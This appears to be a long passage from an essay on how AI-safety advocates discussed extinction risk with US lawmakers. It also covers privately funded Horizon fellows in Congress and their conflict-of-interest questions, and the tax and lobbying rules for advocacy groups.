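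The fullest account is *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a 2023 dialogue between two users of LessWrong, an online forma where many people in AI safety write. One of them, habryka, who helps run the forum, recalled that for about five years people in AI governance had most loudly urged others to say less about existential risk in public, avoid the media and not approach important people. They feared that such talk "would make us look like clowns and would poison the well". The other user, oliviaj, had moved to Washington and found that AI takeover took a long time to explain. She was tempted to mention the worry briefly and move on to a threat closer to the policy under discussion, such as misuse by terrorists or foreign adversaries.

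Some published work from the period fits this account. In *AI Accidents*, a CSET brief, Arnold and Toner (2021) warned that fragile machine-learning systems could fail in cars, power plants, hospitals and weapons, causing growing human, economic and political harm. Accidents are a milder subject than extinction, but the wording doesn't show that they were holding anything back, since such accidents were a real problem that officials could do something about.

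Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, points out that American and European policy papers from before 2023 also did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. The White House's 2016 report on AI did acknowledge that harmful superintelligence might someday be possible, but concluded that this should not be the main driver of policy.

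Congress heard little about human extinction partly because few people in AI governance were talking to it. In the spring of 2023 Akash Wasil, who worked at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, asked others in the field about their dealings with Congress. He recalled in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* that the vast majority had never spoken to a congressional staffer.

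The belief was public. Bostrom's book on superintelligence was a bestseller, and Open Philanthropy had published its reasons for worrying about AI. An aide could have found those reasons by looking up who funded CSET.

### Omitting, softening and misleading

Suppose a researcher who thinks AI may kill everyone is briefing a Senate aide on biological weapons. If she never mentions extinction, because she has half an hour and the bill is about screening DNA orders, she has omitted it. If she calls it a "large-scale accident", she has softened it. If the aide asks what worries her most and she answers "terrorists", she has misled him. A colleague who thinks extinction very unlikely and terrorism likely could give the same briefing without hiding anything.

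Readers can't tell from a report's wording whether its author was avoiding talk of extinction out of tact. Toner has said that most of her team at CSET did not expect AGI to arrive soon and change everything. Much of what looks like restraint there was therefore probably sincere work on other problems.

In the LessWrong dialogue, oliviaj objected to people saying there is "some chance of catastrophe" when they think catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely, but was inclined to accept their saying nothing in meetings where explaining would take too long. The dialogue also discussed tone. An adviser can sincerely say that AI has immense potential and immense risks, that it might get out of control, and that government should balance innovation and safety, without anyone listening guessing that she thinks they might all die.

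Habryka was more troubled by people who hid their beliefs when the subject came up, and gave Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, as an example. As Habryka remembered it, a senator mentioned apocalyptic risks from AI and asked how likely they were and how soon they might come, and Matheny replied that he didn't know. Habryka thought this was evasive. But his recollection is secondhand, and the answer could have been honest, since experts' estimates of the probability range from near zero to near certainty.

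In 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture, set a stricter standard by arguing that hiding one's beliefs in a way that predictably misleads people is lying. They had met many people who wanted progress towards AGI to stop. These people thought this infeasible, so they asked for something smaller while avoiding outright lies. Taken literally, the rule is hard to follow, because every short briefing leaves out most of what the speaker thinks. It makes more sense as a requirement that listeners not leave with a false idea of why the adviser wants the policy.

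### Reasons for restraint

Advisers who avoided mentioning extinction expected officials to dismiss it as science fiction. The evidence for this expectation was thin. Oliviaj had heard secondhand of at least one person in a congressional office whose colleagues took them less seriously after they brought up existential risk. Other staffers had warned that the subject would be poorly received, without giving specific evidence. Since so few people had raised the subject with Congress, hardly anyone knew how Congress would react.

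They also thought that lost credibility would be hard to regain, and that one alarming visitor could damage the credibility of everyone who came after. But hiding one's views also puts credibility at risk. Habryka feared that officials would one day notice a close-knit and very influential group with a shared ideology, learn that its members had played down their beliefs and connections, and react as Americans had to suspected communists in the 1950s. Events can restore the reputation of someone whose warning people once laughed at, as the release of ChatGPT did for some early worriers, but they are unlikely to help someone caught hiding her views.

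Another worry was that alarm could start a race, since people who hear that AI is powerful enough to kill everyone may want to have it first. Elon Musk had already helped found OpenAI while warning that AI endangered humanity. Even oliviaj, who generally favoured openness, leaned towards accepting silence for this reason. Yet the milder language of national security can also encourage a race, and an official who hears that nobody can control AI has at least one reason to wait. Quieter talk did not prevent competition either. *Skepticism towards claims*, a forum post from early 2025, said political discussion had swung dramatically away from catastrophic risk and towards innovation and national competitiveness.

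The most practical reason was that many useful steps don't depend on believing that AI could cause extinction. An official who fears only terrorists can still support testing models for dangerous knowledge or guarding them against theft. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, rejects this reasoning. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, he grants that the remedies for AI-enabled bioterrorism and for superintelligence overlap a little, but thinks it extremely unlikely that governments will find an adequate answer by accident to a problem they have not faced directly.

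People disagree about whether to mention extinction because they disagree about the remedy. If testing and security would make advanced AI safe enough, an adviser loses little by leaving extinction out. But if the only adequate remedy is to stop building more capable systems, she has to mention it, because no official would agree to stop just to prevent deepfakes.

### Wasil's meetings with congressional staff

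Wasil's trip is a rough test of whether staffers would laugh at talk of human extinction. He had 50 to 70 meetings with them in May and June 2023. Before going, he consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance. Most thought the idea was important and neglected but were unsure about it. Several encouraged him to go, especially if he followed their advice on tactics, but one fairly prominent person told him not to. His political experience was mainly student journalism and a student politics institute at Harvard.

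He found staffers to meet by sending a mass email to those who worked on technology policy. Most of the people he met were legislative assistants or legislative correspondents, who rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director. He usually began by introducing CAIS and saying that he worked on "global security risks from advanced AI". Then he outlined his ideas for licensing the most advanced systems and stopped for questions. He was writing up the same ideas in response to a federal agency's request for comment. Staffers often asked to hear more about extinction. Others asked about deepfakes, or how to regulate AI without losing to China.

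He acknowledged that AI might escape human control, but he included this in a longer list of dangers and seldom made it his main point. He later thought he should have emphasized it more.

Most of the people Wasil spoke to had no firm opinion about extinction, though he had half expected them to say it sounded like science fiction. Some could easily see how AI might threaten global security, and some were already worried about something like Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. They were glad someone was working on the problem, but few planned to work on it themselves. In about a tenth of the offices, staff said their member was very interested in AI and might introduce or help lead legislation. Wasil counted about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction and were in a position to help advance a bill.

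His account is weak evidence about Congress as a whole. The staffers had chosen to answer an email about AI, and he was judging his own meetings. He had also opened with "global security", so he was mostly testing the softened version of the message. Nobody compared these staffers with others who heard only about misuse. The meetings also took place six months after ChatGPT came out, so they are weak evidence of how an aide would have reacted in 2019.

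Ridicule was probably not the normal response, since Wasil met none and staffers introduced him to colleagues and to two members of Congress. The greater obstacle was that an aide could accept that AI might kill everyone and still leave it near the bottom of a list of a hundred priorities.

### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May, during Wasil's trip, CAIS published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Wasil had helped to draft the statement but had not expected much from it, since another open letter had already called for a pause in AI development in March. He later estimated that his work on the statement had done over 100 times more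 than many of his other projects.

The statement let advisers rely on the authority of its signatories. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, explained how she uses it in meetings. She is a policy adviser at ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. If she says herself that AI poses an extinction risk, a lawmaker will ask how, and she has to prove it. She therefore quotes the statement, hands over the list of signatories and waits while the lawmaker reads it, sometimes remarking that even Bill Gates is there. When lawmakers suspect technology executives of exaggerating to attract investment, she replies that Hinton left Google to speak out and that some employees were willing to give up equity worth millions of dollars.

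Senators' language changed over the same months. On 16 May, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing on AI by talking about personal data, disinformation and inequality (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). He later read out an old warning by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman AI threatened humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. In July, Blumenthal told three expert witnesses that their evidence had reinforced people's nightmares, and he spoke of "potentially even human extinction" (US Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-108*).

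That December, senators held a private forum whose title included the words "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, wrote in a statement to the forum that if people built AI smarter than themselves before learning how to align it with human goals, the most likely result was human extinction. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank sceptical of such warnings, wanted more research first. Its *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) cited a survey that found it was no longer clear which disaster scenarios experts considered most plausible.

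It is unclear how much of this change the statement caused. Habryka offered two explanations. The first was that the change came when people stopped following the advice to keep quiet, and that they could have done so years earlier, since Musk and Gates had taken the subject seriously in 2015. The second was that everything depended on ChatGPT and GPT-4, and that anyone who had spoken up before then would have been laughed at. Oliviaj was not convinced that people could have spoken out earlier without a backlash. The new systems came out and people began speaking openly within months of each other, so the record doesn't show how much each contributed.

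Some think tanks still avoided talk of extinction. CNAS (2024) presented catastrophic risks with "weighty national security implications" as a neglected subject, separate from "cantankerous, future-oriented debates about existential risks". The statement on extinction also gave critics a new objection. Kayser-Bril, who works for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decision-making, argues that executives talk about extinction to distract from harms such as discrimination. He notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement in September 2023 and seconds later praised voluntary rules the companies had designed. He shows that the warnings were convenient for the industry, but not that the executives were insincere, and his explanation does not cover Hinton or Bengio. An official who accepts his argument has a reason to distrust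 talk of extinction even if she doesn't find it far-fetched.

### A message test with the public

The statement had much less effect on the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the statement came out. They belong to organisations that campaign or advise on AI and other causes, and they wanted to know what would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative.

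In October 2025 the team surveyed 1,063 people in the United States online. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. The team weighted the results by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

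Of the six themes, jobs scored highest, children second, and existential risk lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups and did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own experience.

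The method measures only relative appeal. A respondent who found all 18 messages convincing would still have had to mark one as least compelling every time, so a low score doesn't mean that a message put people off. The team also didn't observe whether anyone signed or wrote anything. Each theme had only three messages, so one clumsy sentence could lower its average, and Trippenbach and colleagues report that this happened with mental health. But existential risk scored poorly with so many groups that poor wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

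The ranking doesn't apply directly to officials, because a staffer can spend half an hour asking how the danger would arise, while a survey respondent reads a sentence and clicks an answer. Governments also employ people to think about remote disasters such as nuclear war, and a defence official can consider such a disaster her responsibility without imagining her own children in it. The ranking matters indirectly to elected officials, because they pay attention to what voters care about. An adviser could reasonably discuss jobs in a leaflet for voters and extinction in a briefing for officials, provided she was willing to tell each audience what she had told the other.

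### The case for candour

Soares has other reasons for speaking plainly besides the poor overlap between remedies. He says people are good at noticing when someone argues from a concern that isn't really theirs, because the arguments never quite make sense, and they conclude that the speaker is confused or dishonest. There may also be too little time to lead officials gradually from familiar problems to superintelligence. He thinks the caution is unnecessary anyway, and recalls dinners at which people "concerned about AI" brought up terrorists and an elected official replied that he was much more worried about AI that improves itself and wipes out humanity, perhaps within three years.

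In 2018 MIRI said it was not trying to persuade anyone, but in 2025 Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Several former national-security officials praised it. One of them, the retired general Jack Shanahan, was sceptical that AI would lead to extinction but thought the proposals deserved serious consideration. His response is a counterexample to the fear that people stop listening when someone talks bluntly about extinction. However, Soares mostly describes people who had agreed to meet him or read his book, and he admits he has no expertise in politics.

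ControlAI has better numbers. Alfour, who is part of its founders' circle, devised its plan for approaching lawmakers. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), he argues that most policymakers have never heard of extinction risk, and that think tanks worry too much about respectability because they mistake this ignorance for resistance. Wasil's staffers lacked firm opinions, which supports Alfour on that point.

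Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings in Britain, 126 of them directly to members of the British Parliament or the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She asked them to support a public statement that began with the warning about extinction. When ControlAI first showed the text to MPs and staffers, they all predicted that nobody would sign a statement that mentioned extinction. One in three of the first 70 or so lawmakers she briefed signed it. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports that over 100 had signed by February 2026. The first ten were the hardest to get, and after 40 or 50, supporters began to introduce their colleagues.

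Lawmakers did sign, contrary to the prediction that none would, but the text was more cautious than ControlAI's own position. It attributed the warning about extinction to Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads. The signatories themselves said that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asked the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful systems. ControlAI wanted a ban, which García Martínez brought up once lawmakers understood the issue better. British politicians also had less at stake than members of Congress, because most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States.

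Speaking candidly did not solve the problem Wasil had found. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to say that he could go home "very aware and still not know what to do". She now brings up practical next steps earlier in the conversation.

ControlAI has also held more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025. It measures this work by counting the briefings and the 195,000 messages it has helped constituents send, but these counts reflect its effort more than lawmakers' agreement. Its candour about extinction limits its choice of allies, because it declines to support measures that don't address that risk, including moratoriums on data centres.

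### How openly Washington discusses it in late 2026

Members of Congress now talk about extinction in public. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that at a House hearing in 2025, Representative Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, called artificial superintelligence one of the largest existential threats the country faced, and Dusty Johnson, a Republican, said he suspected the evidence had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. In April 2026, a House subcommittee's discussion of chatbots and pornographic fakes turned to fears of destruction, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on the website of one member, Rep. Min.

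The largest change came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic after four months and wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that his post drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads an AI alignment team at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 percent.

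Within days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI (Solender 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for senators of both parties on AI's "extraordinary dangers" (Curi 2026, *Scoop*). On 23 September, lawmakers led by Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

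The old fear about credibility has not entirely gone. The senior Democrat on one House committee thought Coxon was wrong and told Solender anonymously that people who came with "extreme predictions like that" usually undermined their own credibility. Solender also found no sign that Republican leaders, who control the agenda, considered the matter pressing, and the Speaker of the House planned a vote only on a narrow bill about data centres.

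Politicians who want to talk about extinction have some support in public opinion. About two in three Americans see at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to a Politico poll cited in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). In the December speech Giella reported, Sanders told the Senate he expected some people to call him an alarmist.

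## Fellows and officials inside government

Fellows are specialists who work for a member of Congress, a committee or a federal agency while an outside organisation pays their salaries. A fellow may work in a congressional office for a year or two, while a visiting adviser usually gets half an hour. Open Philanthropy began paying for fellows in AI and biosecurity in 2022, and by autumn 2023 some of them worked for the senators who were preparing AI legislation.

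### How a privately paid fellow gets into government

Agencies and Congress have separate rules. The main law for agencies is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets them borrow staff from state governments, universities and some non-profits. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency, describes the procedure in its guide *Intergovernment Personnel Act*.

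1. The agency certifies that the non-profit is eligible. One of its main functions must be to provide advice, research, education or similar services to governments or universities. Other agencies can rely on the same certificate.
2. The non-profit employs the person in a career position for at least 90 days.
3. The agency, the non-profit and the employee sign an agreement on duties, pay and conflicts of interest. The agency may cover all, some or none of the cost.
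4. The employee works at the agency for up to two years, which the agency can extend by another two.
5. The employee returns to the non-profit.

The guide tells agencies not to offer these people permanent jobs and warns against using the programme "to facilitate career changes". This is somewhat at odds with fellowships that promise to launch a career in public service, although a former fellow can still apply for a government job like anyone else.

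The regulation that implements the 1970 act, eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), lists the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office among the bodies it covers, but not members' offices or committees. Each chamber has its own rules for fellows. Journalists have nevertheless cited the act as the authority for fellows in Congress too.

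The House generally forbids members to accept private money or free labour for official work. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) makes an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and give no undue advantage to special interests. Members may choose their fellows but may not raise money for the programmes that supply them. A fellow may not do anything that benefits his sponsor, directly or indirectly, apart from what he learns. In one of the manual's examples, a drug company keeps paying a scientist while she spends a year with the Science Committee. The committee may accept her help if she stays away from bills that would directly benefit the company.

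The Senate has a similar rule and requires more paperwork. According to guidance from the Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021), an office must file a report on each fellow paid by an outside source when the fellowship starts, every quarter, and when it ends. Each report includes who pays the fellow and how much.

Two older programmes had made such fellows familiar in Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run one for about 50 years. Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, reported that the programme had placed more than 270 scientists and engineers in Congress and the agencies that year, mostly with money from the federal government, science foundations and non-profits.

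TechCongress is smaller and places only technologists. Its founder, Travis Moore, was a House aide working on a cybersecurity bill when he found nobody in Congress could answer his technical questions. He had to ask a large technology company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable". TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists fellows for every year since 2016, including 15 in 2026. A LinkedIn co-founder paid for its start, but it later stopped taking corporate money. Moore told Bordelon that he was wary of applicants who wanted to work only on AI.

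### From Open Philanthropy's fellowship to the Horizon Institute

Open Philanthropy copied much of this model. Its technology policy fellowship trained people, helped them find a host and paid for their time there. It differed by concentrating on AI and biosecurity and by placing some fellows at think tanks. In January 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the first cohort. The money went to individual fellows and some of their hosts, according to *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* (2022) from Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna make many of their grants.

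The organisers began as consultants to Open Philanthropy and in 2022 set up their own non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which could pay fellows directly. Its executive director is Remco Zwetsloot, who had worked at CSET on the migration of AI researchers.

Fellows now apply in the summer for the following year. According to Opportunity Desk, a website that lists fellowships, the 2026 fellows train remotely and part-time from January to March, are then matched with hosts, and are placed by the summer. Horizon pays fellows from $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year, depending on experience, for one or two years, according to a notice from Rutgers University. Because Horizon pays, the host gets a specialist it might not have been able to afford.

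Few people outside the field had heard of Horizon until October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three main lieutenants on AI legislation to Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and think tanks including RAND and CSET.

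Two years later the list was longer and included more Republican offices. In November 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon had also placed fellows in the White House and at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. By July 2026 it had more than 100 current and former fellows and was recruiting for 2027, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

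Horizon's funders are harder to trace than its fellows. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* record $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million, or 39 percent. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manage charitable accounts for individual donors and don't have to disclose whose account a gift came from. Horizon says it has many donors, but the filings don't show how many of them share Open Philanthropy's concerns. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of the budget still came from Open Philanthropy.

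### The conflict-of-interest objection

Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that the Horizon fellowships were a conflict of interest. His argument is that fellows help shape legislation in which their funder has a stake, and that nobody should work in Congress on matters in which their funder has a stake.

There is good evidence that fellows help shape legislation. Open Philanthropy said on its website that they would draft bills and educate members, and at least two attended a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. The Senate offices mostly replied that someone else made the decisions. Heinrich's spokesperson said his fellow always worked under senior aides, and Young's said his fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had limited involvement in AI policy. An aide at the Commerce Committee said its fellow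 had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidised chip factories. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Supervision limits a fellow's influence, but a senior aide who knows little about AI will often rely on the one person in the office who understands it.

Stretton cited Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic to show that the funder had an interest, and described the fellows as the AI industry's staff. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for the foundation, called it "misguided" to think that money motivated the funders or their grantees. He also argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden the largest companies most. Levine addressed only financial interests, but Open Philanthropy had spent years trying to prevent an AI catastrophe and cared what Congress did about AI whether or not anyone profited.

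The hardest part of the argument is whether such an interest should disqualify a fellow. The people who wrote the current rules evidently had businesses in mind. At an agency, criminal law keeps a fellow out of matters in which his organisation has a financial interest. The Senate's rule covers issues related to the interest of the "company or industry" that pays him, according to POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*. The House's ban on indirect benefits is broader, but it is unclear whether a foundation "benefits" when Congress passes a law that the foundation thinks will save lives.

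Applied strictly, Stretton's standard would bar AI fellows from working on AI whenever their funders had views about it, and most offices would then have no use for them. A stricter arrangement is possible, though. POGO itself sponsors congressional fellows, who agree in writing not to work on anything that would benefit it. It publishes their stipends and talks to them only about employment matters. Horizon could easily publish its fellows' stipends, but limiting contact in this way would be harder because it promises them mentoring and a network.

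David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned about disclosure. He thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide their connection to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the AI companies. He asked people to imagine the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobby, getting a supposedly separate foundation to pay for foreign-policy experts in Congress.

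The connection was public, since Horizon listed its fellows online and Open Philanthropy had published the first grant. But Senate forms need not identify the donors behind a fellowship programme. POGO describes four fellows whose forms named only the Asian Pacific American Institute for Congressional Studies, which had sponsors such as Coca-Cola and the American Petroleum Institute. Many forms are also never filed. The AAAS directory lists 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018, and POGO could find both required forms for only 30 percent of those fellows. The House requires no such report. These findings support Skaggs's call for full disclosure, which Congress could require without judging anyone's motives.

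Stretton made the same complaint about AAAS that December. Over dinner in July, Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising OpenAI, had suggested a special group of AI fellows to the head of AAAS. By October, six were in Senate offices. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 percent of the money, and Horizon gave $150,000. AAAS said the companies had no say over who the fellows were or where they went. But Congress was thinking of regulating these companies, so the conflict was more direct than at Horizon.

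### Were fellows chosen for their views?

Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, did not direct fellows to particular offices and had fellows who disagreed about existential risk. Open Philanthropy also denied screening anyone.

When Open Philanthropy was recruiting its first fellows in 2021, it wanted more people to work on both American policy and its own longtermist priorities. It was particularly keen on applicants who shared its focus on the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology. Politico found a document, last updated in August 2022, saying that the programme would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". The document also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. By October 2023, Horizon's page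 about the fellowship did not include the sentence about shared interests.

Someone who studies pandemics may be interested in catastrophic risks without believing they are likely. Still, the funder preferred people who cared about its subjects, at least for the early cohorts. A programme that advertises to effective altruists will also attract many of them, even if it doesn't ask applicants about their beliefs.

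Later evidence suggests that the fellows' views are more varied. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows held a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism. The source was unnamed and friendly to Horizon, but some fellows have also published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI or against burdensome regulation. Nobody has published a survey of the fellows' opinions.

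### Careers between think tanks and government

Experienced people also move in and out of government without fellowships. Jason Matheny went from IARPA to CSET, the White House and then RAND. In April and May 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for work on AI risks and $10 million for biosecurity, to spend as Matheny saw fit. Matheny recommended to the House Science Committee that advanced AI be licensed. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* (2024), he later put part of a further gift of $2.5 million towards a training programme in technology policy.

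Jeff Alstott worked with Matheny in the White House and then became an information scientist at RAND. In April 2023 he emailed a detailed plan for licensing AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He wrote that he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties and that it was "not a RAND report", and he asked the members to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson said the plan was not yet final. That September Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risks from AI. Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

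Joseph Keller, a member of Open Philanthropy's first cohort, came to the fellowship by a more ordinary route. His biography on the Open Philanthropy website says he had been an AAAS fellow at the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research. He then handled relations with Congress and federal agencies for the American Psychological Association, on subjects including AI and the future of work. The Open Philanthropy fellowship took him to the Brookings Institution, a think tank. Nothing in that history suggests he came from effective altruism.

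Former officials know which office can act on a proposal and how to word it, and staffers take their calls. This knowledge and access make their advice more useful, but also let a proposal circulate widely before opponents see it. Dozens of congressional staffers could read Alstott's licensing plan, but Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who feared that licensing would entrench the leading companies, could not have looked it up to respond.

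Most fellows are at an earlier stage and hope to stay. Founders Pledge's favourable assessment, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, found that every fellow who had finished had remained in policy or public service, though it was too early to judge the effect on their careers. Moore said two-thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to stay in Congress but just under a third could. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, complained to Bordelon that most technology fellows leave within a year or two and take their knowledge with them. The Washington Examiner presented job offers to Horizon fellows as a way for Horizon's influence to persist. On Kosar's view, Congress needs more such offers, and once an office hires a fellow, taxpayers pay her salary and the formal conflict of interest ends.

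### Telling experts from advocates

A fellowship programme can supply expertise, which helps an office do better what it already wants to do, or place advocates, who move the office towards what the funder wants. The same fellow can do both. For example, a fellow who has worked at OpenAI can explain to a senator how companies test a model, and may also persuade him that companies should need a licence to build one.

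Much of the evidence cited fits either description. The Washington Examiner reported that one Horizon fellow had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and that another had studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Many effective altruists favour such controls, but anyone in those jobs would probably have worked on them. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a fellow while his office was writing letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced a bill to give American customers priority in buying advanced chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had played any part, and many Republicans who had never met a Horizon fellow wanted to restrict China's access to chips. Placing fellows with both parties also proves little, since a funder seeking influence would want allies in both.

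Horizon could provide better evidence by surveying all its applicants anonymously about AI risk and publishing how the views of those it accepted differed from those it rejected. Researchers could then compare offices that got a Horizon fellow with similar offices that asked for one and didn't. If only the offices with Horizon fellows moved towards licensing or export controls, that would suggest advocacy, especially if offices with AAAS or TechCongress fellows had not moved the same way. If the offices with Horizon fellows instead wrote more workable bills that followed the member's existing views, that would suggest expertise. Records of contact between funders and fellows during a placement would also help, as would examples of fellows who argued against the funder's position and still got their second year. None of this evidence is public. The early recruitment material points towards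 advocacy and the dissenting essays point away from it, but neither is much evidence of what fellows did at work.

Congress could avoid the question by paying for its own experts. Horizon's recorded grants averaged about $10 million a year from 2022 to 2024. The Office of Technology Assessment cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money, according to Transformer. Kosar told Transformer that voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians will argue for more. Zwetsloot says he hopes programmes like his will one day be unnecessary. In October 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was recruiting an AI fellow for his staff. Irwin (2026) reported in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* that no other House member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI.

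## Advocacy and lobbying groups founded in 2023

In 2023, people worried about catastrophic risks from AI founded three groups to ask Congress for legislation. Fellows may not lobby for their sponsors, and most think tanks prefer informing Congress about bills to asking for them. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) opened in June, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in July, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in the autumn. By then CSET was more than four years old and the Future of Humanity Institute was 18. Tax law and fear of premature regulation explain some of the delay in starting advocacy groups.

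### What the law allows

American non-profits are known by the subsections of the tax code that exempt them. Donors to a 501(c)(3), or charity, can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but the charity must keep lobbying to a minor part of its work and stay out of elections. A 501(c)(4), or advocacy group, may lobby without limit and spend money on elections as long as they are not its main business, but its donors get no deduction.

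| Type of organisation | Deductible gifts | Lobbying | Spending on candidates | Names its donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Yes | Almost none | None | Yes |
| Charity, 501(c)(3) | Yes | Limited | None | No |
| Advocacy group, 501(c)(4) | No | Unlimited | Some | No |
| Super PAC | No | Not its purpose | Unlimited, if independent of the candidate | Yes |

Charities can opt for a numerical limit on lobbying. It starts at 20 percent of the first $500,000 a charity spends in a year, falls in steps to 5 percent of further spending, and never exceeds $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year may spend up to $250,000 of it on lobbying. Private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company, have no such allowance. A foundation that lobbies, or earmarks a grant for lobbying, owes a tax of 20 percent on the money, and a much larger one if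 it does not correct the mistake.

The tax code defines lobbying more narrowly than most people would. A charity lobbies when it tells legislators how to act on specific legislation, or urges the public to tell them. A study that favours a bill doesn't count if it gives readers enough facts to make up their own minds and doesn't tell them to call Congress. Advice that a committee requested in writing doesn't count either. So a think tank can use a foundation's money to publish a report on licensing AI developers, and to testify about it if a committee asks in writing. It needs other money to ask senators to vote for the licensing bill.

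Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, an organisation must register if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying (the threshold since 2025) and has an employee who contacts officials more than once and spends at least a fifth of her working time on lobbying. It files quarterly reports listing its lobbyists, the issues and an estimate of its spending to the nearest $10,000. The reports don't include which offices a lobbyist visited or which side she took. Testimony and public comments on proposed rules don't count as lobbying contacts, so a researcher can do a good deal in Washington without registering.

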